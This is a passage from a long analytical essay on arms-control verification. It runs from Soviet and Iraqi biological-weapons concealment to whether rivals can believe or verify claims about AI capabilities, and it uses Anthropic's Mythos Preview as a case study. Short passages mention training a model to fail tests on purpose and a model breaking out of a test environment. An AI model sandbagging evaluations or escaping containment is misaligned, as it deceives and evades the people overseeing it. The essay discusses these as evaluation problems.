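Britain had proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two countries removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

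At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work.

American intelligence may have made it harder for Moscow to believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

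Scholars disagree about how much the deception mattered. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake". *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that they thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never stopped. But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that, after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, he had concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee documents he had seen never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

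Soviet biologists also had their own reasons to want the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that Soviet biology had fallen behind and that scientists appealed to military needs to bring genetic engineering into the country. Baidu and the Ministry of Science and Technology may have used the excitement over AI in China similarly, though the biologists made their case in secret.

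Soviet leaders could justify expansion whether or not they believed Nixon. If the United States was lying, they needed to keep up with it, and if it was telling the truth, they could get ahead without any inspector finding out. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty without verification did little to change it. That reasoning does not explain what they wanted the weapons for, since they already had a huge nuclear arsenal and secret weapons could not deter anyone. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not settle that question in their 900-page book.

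### The Sverdlovsk accident

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, and the US government raised the matter publicly in March 1980. The Soviet government denied the allegation and accused the Americans of harming the Biological Weapons Convention.

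The evidence was poor enough for independent experts to doubt it. Meselson, who had argued for Nixon's renunciation, reviewed the intelligence reports and was sceptical. National Security Archive documents show that he questioned the reliability of the sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time also reported seeing nothing unusual.

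Meselson could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Two local pathologists had saved tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, and his colleague Jeanne Guillemin interviewed the victims' families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Meselson called this "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

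By then fifteen years had passed since the accident. It had shown Soviet leaders that their programme could kill their own people, but it did not encourage restraint at the time. Fallout from Castle Bravo had angered other countries, but the anthrax killed only Soviet citizens, and the government could control what the survivors heard. Soviet leaders also could not discuss the accident honestly without revealing that they were breaking the treaty. They covered it up and continued the programme.

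### Pasechnik and the private protests

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in all the visits that followed, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Western governments had collected a lot of intelligence by then, but that it took Pasechnik's account to get their leaders' attention.

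Officials in Moscow realised what Pasechnik might reveal. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans and telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet statement on biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published the Kremlin papers that record this argument.

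On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in private, because their governments had much else to settle with President Gorbachev, including the future of Germany, and did not want to weaken him. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter giving a selective account of the programme. Hoffman takes the letter as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. But Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was offensive and illegal when he denied its existence to Western leaders.

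Two days after Zaikov's letter, the American Secretary of State, James Baker, handed a paper on the programme to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in the back of a limousine. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true, but would check. In August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen British and American approaches between May 1990 and July 1991, none of which persuaded Gorbachev to close the programme. But Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit, and in January 1991 they saw four Biopreparat institutes. The Soviets had used the long negotiations over the terms of the visit to clean up. At one institute, the hosts kept visitors out of some laboratories by falsely claiming the rooms were under quarantine. At another, technicians admitted doing research on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them.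 The visits made the experts more suspicious.

The Soviet Union also began to destroy its stocks, apparently in late 1989, around the time Pasechnik left. The timing suggests that exposure helped, but the leadership had been discussing destroying them since November 1986, partly because it expected inspectors under a future chemical weapons treaty. It planned to keep the rest of the programme.

### What Alibek saw in America

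Gorbachev had asked for nothing in return for his invitation, but by late 1990 his negotiators expected to visit Western sites too. In December 1991 a Soviet team went to four sites in the United States, three of which had belonged to the old American programme. The team found dilapidated bunkers and derelict equipment, then claimed that the Americans had mothballed their capability and could revive it.

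Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, was on the team and came to a different conclusion. He later wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the visit convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, but that his superiors wanted a report saying it did. He defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived their visitors the year before. In 1998 he testified publicly to Congress about the Soviet programme.

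Openness therefore persuaded Alibek, who had the expertise to judge what he saw. The organisation that had sent him did not change its position, because the people who ran the Soviet programme needed an American threat to justify it.

Alibek was sometimes wrong. He wrote of plans to put biological weapons on long-range missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a weapon. Kelly still considered defectors' information crucial, because inspectors needed something to check their hosts' explanations against.

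### Yeltsin's admission

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States pressed the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to admit publicly that the offensive programme had existed. He did so in 1992 and issued a decree ending it that April. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to Leitenberg, he also promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, but they stayed in their posts. The same officials had advised him in January to continue the programme.

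The Spectator (1993) reports that Russian diplomats assured the United Nations that all offensive work had stopped on the day of Yeltsin's decree. By August the British and American governments had information from another defector that the work was continuing, and they again protested in private.

Yeltsin's admission in 1992 probably owed more to the change of leader in Moscow than to publicity. Yeltsin could blame his predecessors and wanted Western help, whereas Gorbachev would have had to admit that he had lied. Nearly two years of private protests had produced denials, but a public accusation by the United States in 1980, based on weaker evidence, had also failed to get an admission. Private pressure did get inspectors into four laboratories while Gorbachev was in power, and a public accusation might have made it harder for him to let them in.

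Both methods had drawbacks. Because Britain and America kept the reports of their visits classified, other members of the treaty could not judge the evidence. Yeltsin's public admission made the problem look solved. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2014), Christopher Davis, who had helped to debrief Pasechnik for British intelligence, blames a "myth" that Russia had confessed and destroyed its weapons. He thought this made officials reluctant to raise the subject while relations with Russia were improving.

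### Why the inspections broke down

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Trilateral Statement. They agreed that biological weapons "have no place in their armed forces", according to the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site at any time, with visits to military sites to follow once the three governments had settled the procedures.

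The experts visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large production lines in buildings hardened against attack. But each round of visits was limited to four sites, and the Russians defined a site by its legal owner. If a suspicious building next door belonged to another organisation, visitors could enter it only by giving up a visit elsewhere. When a British minister listed the visits for Parliament in April 1994, every site visited so far had been non-military (Hansard, 1994).

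In early 1994 Russian experts made return visits to an American government laboratory for animal diseases, a British company that had packaged anthrax vaccine for troops in the Gulf War, and two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer, but they alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry.

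Talks in London that April covered rules for future visits. Russia wanted to limit visits to two days and have both sides agree on the objectives in advance. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own past programmes, but Russia did not give one until October, and it fell far short of what they expected. Russia also wanted access to American military laboratories in other countries. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the United States never answered.

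Davis traces the failure to reciprocity, which American diplomats had accepted at the first meeting in 1990. Since Britain and America had no biological weapons, the Russians could ask for access they knew their hosts would refuse, then accuse them of hiding something. In the nuclear experiment of 1988, reciprocal visits had worked because each side had a bomb for the other to measure. Kelly agreed that reciprocity drew attention away from Russia, but thought it also kept the process going and made it easier for the directors of secret Soviet institutes to accept foreign visitors. If he is right, insisting on one-sided visits might have led to no visits.

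Western leaders also had more urgent business with Russia, including the security of its nuclear weapons. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin lost interest in the biological weapons issue long before the talks ended, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

American and European programmes gained more access than the inspections did by paying former weapons institutes to do civilian research. Through this work, foreigners had regular access to the Biopreparat and agricultural sites. Leitenberg was satisfied that those sites had turned to legitimate work, and believed that almost no weapons expertise had spread to other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that participants thought the personal relationships formed in these programmes could help to stop such weapons from spreading. However, Russia's economic collapse made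 its scientists unusually willing to accept this funding, and the three main military laboratories never opened to foreigners. Zilinskas reports that senior officials under President Putin have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

### Iraq's admissions

Iraq faced much harsher inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes, and a UN commission could search almost anywhere. Iraq still denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. In July 1995, after inspectors had traced imports that Iraq could not explain, it admitted to producing the material for the weapons but denied putting any of it into them. In August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted to the weapons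 as well. The inspectors destroyed Iraq's main production plant in 1996.

Kelly, who also worked for the UN commission, noticed the similarity to the Soviet case. Both governments denied everything until a defector gave a credible account, then admitted only part of it. He wrote in 2002 that it was "remotely possible" that both had ended their programmes, but that their refusal to account for them fully would keep others suspicious.

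After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies found no biological weapons, and American investigators concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. Exposure and forceful inspection had helped to disarm Iraq, but they had also shown how well its government could lie, so its later denials were weak evidence even when they were accurate. A government with a record of concealment may have to be far more open to prove that it has stopped than it would have had to be at the start.

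### The protocol of 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add the verification the treaty lacked. Like earlier arms control agreements, it included declarations of relevant facilities, routine visits, and inspections at short notice when one country suspected another. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote its objection that the protocol would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". The United States also argued that the measures would not catch cheats. Kelly thought the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits was one reason for the decision.

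Both supporters and opponents of inspections could cite the Soviet case. It proved that a state could break an unverified treaty for years, which was the best reason to have inspectors. But trained inspectors with a defector's directions had entered Soviet laboratories and found no conclusive proof, so a routine visit to an unknown plant seemed unlikely to do better. Kelly himself doubted that any existing inspection system could establish whether Russia had given up its weapons.

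Verification is hard because the same equipment can serve both medicine and weapons. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 plants are doing secret weapons work, and that a visit raises suspicion at 80% of those plants and 5% of the innocent ones. Visiting all 1,000 would raise suspicion at 4 guilty plants and about 50 innocent ones, so more than 90% of the suspected plants would be innocent. Inspectors could clear most of them only by looking more closely, which would expose more of the companies' commercial secrets. Much of the burden of verification would therefore fall on companies that nobody had accused of anything.

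Governments wanted to protect secrets as well. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States was doing secret biodefence research close to the limits of the treaty. Diplomats cited in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) said that Washington had left this work out of its annual declarations to other members. The research may have been legal, but outsiders could not easily tell it from an offensive programme, and Soviet officials had used the same ambiguity to conceal one.

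A few weeks later, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The attacks made the danger obvious but did not revive the protocol. The American government called for tougher action against treaty violators and publicly named countries it suspected, but it wanted the verification talks to end. Jenni Rissanen thought its accusations unintentionally strengthened the case for inspectors, who could have checked them. In November 2002 the treaty's members agreed to meet every year but not to negotiate verification.

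Britain and the United States had never taken their evidence against Moscow to the Security Council, where a veto would have blocked any investigation. According to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, Russia was the first country to use that procedure, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty. The Council rejected its request for an investigation. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* includes a chapter on a working group in which the treaty's members are again discussing how to check compliance.

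## Can a rival believe what it is shown about an AI system?

Soviet and Iraqi officials had to convince foreign inspectors that they had no secret weapons. A state that displays an AI system has an easier task in one respect, because it wants to prove that a capability exists and can point to what the system has done. But a rival usually sees only the finished result, so it cannot tell how many attempts the system needed, how much human help it had or what the computing cost. The rival may also suspect the developer of exaggerating to impress investors.

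### What makes a signal costly

The idea of a costly signal comes from economics. In a 1973 paper on the job market, Michael Spence considered employers who cannot tell able applicants from weaker ones. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by 10, and getting one costs an able student 6 in money and effort but a weaker student 14. Only able students will enrol, so employers can rely on the degree even if students learn nothing useful on the course. If the course became easier and cost weaker students only 8, everyone would enrol and employers would learn nothing from the degree. A signal works only if it costs more for people who lack the quality it is meant to show.

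James Fearon applied this reasoning to states. Patell and Guest cite his example of a government that mobilises its troops in a crisis. Mobilisation is expensive, and a government that cared little about the dispute would not bother, so a rival can take mobilisation as evidence of resolve. Mobilising also makes the government more likely to win a war, which changes what it has to gain from fighting.

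The four kinds of costly signal described earlier concern a state's intentions. A display of ability is more convincing the harder it would be for a weaker developer to produce the same result. Nobody could have faked the explosion at Hiroshima, but there are several ways to make an AI system look stronger than it is.

### How a weaker system can look strong

A developer can run a model many times and show a rival only the successful run. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini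 and colleagues give both figures and point out that the smaller one makes sense only in hindsight. A rival that saw only the successful run would think the model far more efficient than it was.

People may also have helped the model find the flaws. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, quotes an expert who accepted some of the results but complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans was unclear. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model found almost all the flaws without human intervention after an opening request. But their engineers had written software that prompted the model to rank files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, ran many copies of it on different files and had a final copy check each report. A foreign government has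 to rely on the company's account of how much the engineers contributed.

Computing power can make up for some lack of skill. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) for each attempt at a simulated attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that results were still improving at that limit. A rival therefore learns little from a demonstration unless it also knows how much computing power was used. Even an honest demonstration may understate what a government with more computing power could do.

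### Abilities that tests miss

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat test results as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. In their model, each test detects a certain level of danger, and evaluators report the highest level they detect. Because tests can miss abilities, this estimate tends to be too low. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that the estimate falls short by at least d levels is

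exp(−kd)

where k measures how sensitive the tests are. At k = 1 there is a 14% chance of underestimating the danger by two levels or more. At k = 0.5 the chance is 37%. Gaps in the tests matter too: if a system has reached level 10 but the hardest test is at level 6, evaluators will never report more than 6.

This happens often, because models outgrow tests quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford report saying that evaluations researchers had expected to be challenging for years were "saturated in months". Carlini and colleagues had to look for unknown flaws in real software partly because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated their existing tests.

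Bova and colleagues' model assumes that a test never credits an AI system with an ability it lacks. Tests run in simulations can violate this assumption. AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks that had no active defenders, and did not penalize it for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Such a test can overstate the damage a system could do even while it understates the system's skill.

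A test result may also understate what a model can do. A government could train a model to fail on purpose, and a foreign observer who saw only the poor result would have little way to tell.

A success is therefore much better evidence than a failure. This helps a state that wants to prove its AI has a capability, but a state that wants to reassure a rival that its AI cannot design weapons will find it much harder to be believed.

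### What to show and what to hide

Some capabilities depend on secrecy, unlike a tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long give the example of American success at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. A government with such a capability can keep it secret and deter nobody, or prove it and risk losing it. If the government claims the capability without proof, its adversary will probably not believe it.

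Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask whether it is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. The United States allegedly developed a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems in the early 1980s, and kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, it released intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and Soviet commanders were likely to resist an expensive change of procedures.

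A third possibility is to reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were real while feeding it false technical details. By 1988 the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that observers can misjudge even weapons in plain view. Soviet warships looked more formidable than better American ships because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while the American ships kept their missiles inside the hull.

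A state has reason to hide the software flaws it knows about, because an attacker can use a flaw only until the software's owner learns of it and users install the fix. But an AI model that finds flaws can go on finding them. The model's owner can reveal ten as proof and keep thousands, so it loses much less than an intelligence agency that had only ten to begin with. For the same reason, a rival can patch those ten without becoming much safer.

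The greater risk is that a demonstration helps a rival build its own version. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated the spread of technology in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's work on secret capabilities. A developer with access to a rival's AI model can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on an industrial scale. Restricting access makes distillation harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the model can do.

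### Claude Mythos Preview

The announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a good test of these ideas, because Anthropic wanted the world to believe its claims about a model that few people could use. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues also described an experiment that tested whether a model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when they repeated the experiment.

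According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, received access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, along with more than 40 others that maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use. In June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

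More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been patched when Carlini and colleagues wrote, so they withheld the details and admitted that this made some claims difficult to verify. They offered hashes as a partial substitute. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and nobody can practically work back from the code to the file or find another file that gives the same code. Anthropic published hashes of its secret reports and promised to release the reports after the owners had dealt with the flaws, at most 135 days after it had told them. Anyone could then use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had the reports in April, but could not tell from them whether a model or a person had written the reports.

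AISI provided outside evidence of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The model succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

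In June the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models could exploit known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). Some people had thought the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The April version completed a second AISI simulation in three of ten attempts, which the model had failed to do in the first tests AISI published.

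Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already searched, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Even so, Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. Reaching that conclusion took two months and several independent sources, and Epoch AI still could not fully separate the model's skill from the money spent on using it.

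#### How Chinese writers saw it

Few Chinese observers openly doubted what Mythos Preview could do, even though they could not use it, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions. Many were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. A writer for Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined the company choosing whom to protect from hackers based on their values and how much they paid, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too". The technology account Cyber Zen Heart thought Anthropic was genuinely worried about safety but was also setting a higher price before a possible IPO.

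Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC took the model seriously enough to worry about Chinese companies being left out. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the open-source software in which the model had found flaws. Foreign companies in Anthropic's programme could learn about these flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own.

A selection of translated articles may not represent wider opinion, but there is other evidence that people in China believed the claims. Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026) reports that nearly 100 representatives of regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms attended a June seminar on the financial risks. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cited Bloomberg's report that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential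 offensive weapon and resented having no access to it even for ordinary use.

Anthropic thus convinced an audience that could not check its claims, probably because respected outsiders had tested the model and large companies were patching the flaws it had found. But these officials, though they believed in the capability, saw it as an American weapon rather than a danger shared by both countries.

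### How rivals misread signals

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks at how governments and companies can reveal their intentions in AI. It warns that not all signals are intentional, that a company may think about costs differently from a government, and that officials who lack the right context may misinterpret what they see. A sender may also give contradictory signals at the same time.

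One of the study's examples is Anthropic's earlier decision to delay its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Giving up early sales was a costly way for Anthropic to show that it would not cut corners. The restriction of Mythos Preview looks like a stronger signal of the same kind, since the company kept its best model off the general market. But if scarcity allowed Anthropic to charge more or made its shares more attractive, as the Chinese writers suspected, the restriction cost it less than it seemed to and might have cost it nothing.

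Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University similarly argue in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that the mandatory safety tests Anthropic proposes would be a small burden for Anthropic, which already pays for such work, and a large one for its smaller competitors. If so, Anthropic's support for the tests is weak evidence that it is really concerned about safety, because a company that cared only about its market position might support them too.

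Anthropic's announcement also sent mixed messages. It described a danger to software that everyone uses, then said the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes a Chinese post from August that described American talk of control as an attempt to make China accept an order "partly defined by American companies". Someone could make that objection while accepting that the danger is real.

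Governments have more persuasive ways than demonstrations to show that they are worried about AI. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some people in China argue that if the United States were concerned about advanced AI, it would first strengthen its governance at home. Domestic rules would be convincing evidence of concern, because a government that only wanted to slow its rival would not want to burden its own companies.

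Military uses make intentions even harder to judge. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models are easy to convert from civilian to military use, so a state can learn little about a rival's plans from seeing it develop one. CSET recommends that rivals discuss signals in advance and include them in exercises, so that each can learn how the other would interpret them.

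### Proofs that anyone can check

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. If its author writes it in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. A mathematician then only has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Suppose an American company publishes a formal proof, found by its AI system, that settles a question mathematicians have worked on for decades. A scientist in Beijing could check the proof without access to the model and without trusting the company. The possibility that a person secretly helped would not be a serious worry either, since anyone able to supply the proof could have become famous by publishing it. The proof would not show how many attempts the model made or how much they cost.

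A proof of this kind gives a rival strong evidence of reasoning ability and reveals nothing the rival could use in an attack, but for the same reason it is poor evidence of danger. An official might infer that a system able to solve such problems could also plan cyberattacks or help build better AI, but the proof itself would not show this, and he might just as well decide that his country needed such a system.

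AI results in cryptography, the mathematics of codes, come closer to demonstrating a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an improved attack, discovered with Mythos Preview, on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Browsers use such schemes to confirm that a website is authentic, so weaknesses in the widely used ones could expose billions of people. Specialists can check a published attack, and people can switch to a different scheme before anyone exploits it. Results like this may be the best compromise between a proof that threatens nobody and a working attack that its owner would be afraid to reveal.

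### Designing a believable demonstration

To get a rival to believe a demonstration, a government could give up some control over it. The table compares simply publishing a result with several ways of giving up control.

| Method | What it helps to rule out | What the owner gives away | What the rival must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash, then the file | Inventing the result later | One result | Wait, and trust the owner about how it was found |
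| Publish a checkable proof | A false result | One result | Run a proof checker |
| Let the rival choose the tasks | Showing only the easy tasks | The model's answers | Reveal which tasks it cares about |
| Test jointly | Hidden human help | Answers and testing methods | Send experts, and perhaps accept a return visit |
| Use a third party | Most kinds of staging | Access for the tester | Trust the tester |
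| Share a test for the rival's own model | Staging by the owner | The design of the test | Have a similar model |

A demonstration is much more convincing when the rival chooses the tasks. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a certain kind of task. Its owner can try 100 tasks in private and show the rival only ten that the model solved. If the rival picks ten at random instead, the model will solve three on average, and the chance of a perfect score is about one in 170,000. The rival can also set many tasks with a short deadline, so that a hidden team of people could not finish them in time.

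China Books Review suggests a version of this as part of a bargain. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would run Mythos on the code of selected Chinese companies, up to a fixed number of tokens. The companies would learn about real flaws in their own software, which is more convincing than a report about someone else's, and they could plant a few known flaws to see whether the model caught them. But they would have to show their code and its weaknesses to an American company, and the token limit would prevent them from seeing the model at its best. The Chinese government might decide that the proof was not worth revealing those weaknesses.

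Joint testing would let the rival's experts watch the tests, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. The experts would learn less from watching a computer than from measuring a shock wave, because they could not see whether the model being tested was the owner's best. Joint testing might also teach them enough about the testing methods to improve their own models.

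A third party could test the model and report only scores and budgets to the rival, without sharing the model or its answers. AISI has the skills for this, but Britain is an American ally, so Beijing may not accept its word in a dispute. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. A body that both governments helped staff could also run tests, but it would still depend on the owner to hand over the right version of the model.

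The last method in the table is probably the most convincing way to show a shared danger. If an American company reports that its model broke out of a test environment, Chinese officials may suspect that the company trained it to do so or that its engineers were careless. If Chinese researchers run the same test on a Chinese model and it also breaks out, neither explanation accounts for the result. The American company would have revealed only the design of the test. However, Chinese officials might keep the result secret, and Washington would then not know that they were worried.

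Whatever method they choose, rivals would have to agree on it quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, after a year of talks about how to run the test, models could complete tasks about six times as long.

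## Can each side check that the other is holding back?

A state that wants limits on AI still has to know whether its rival is keeping to them. States seldom agree to let inspectors go wherever they like, even though this would let a state prove it isn't cheating and save both sides the cost of an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own country attack.

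### Seeing enough but not too much

In one model, a state might arm in secret while its rival monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating gains a state 30 if it goes unnoticed and costs it 20 if its rival finds out. Deterring it then requires at least a 60% chance of detection. Suppose also that the deal is worth 10 to the monitoring state, but inspections this thorough would reveal enough to make an attack worth 15. The inspected state would have to refuse them. If a better sensor gave the same 60% chance while revealing only enough to make an attack worth 5, both states could sign.

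Iraq in the 1990s shows how serious this problem can be. Its government obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

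Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors might have caught the switch, but Britain feared that they would also discover the "bareness of the cupboard", as a minister described the weakness of its forces.

In their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to check compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn about other weapons. Early American proposals would have let inspectors into almost any missile plant. The treaty instead relied on narrower inspections, some of which used a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

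An AI data centre holds many secrets in one building. Inspectors might learn how a company trains its models, what its military customers use them for, or how far behind it is. They would also see the power and cooling systems, and that knowledge would help a state plan the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, but the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust the inspectors.

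### What outsiders can see

According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The buildings, chips and electricity needed for training are therefore easier to observe than anything that happens later. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file of about a terabyte for the best open models, so a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Outsiders also cannot see new algorithms, or tell when a company is using an unreleased model for its own research. This is the hidden progress that made pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

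Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, calls verification "more vexing" for AI than for missiles. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he adds that a single model can both advance science and help to kill people, whereas the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear.

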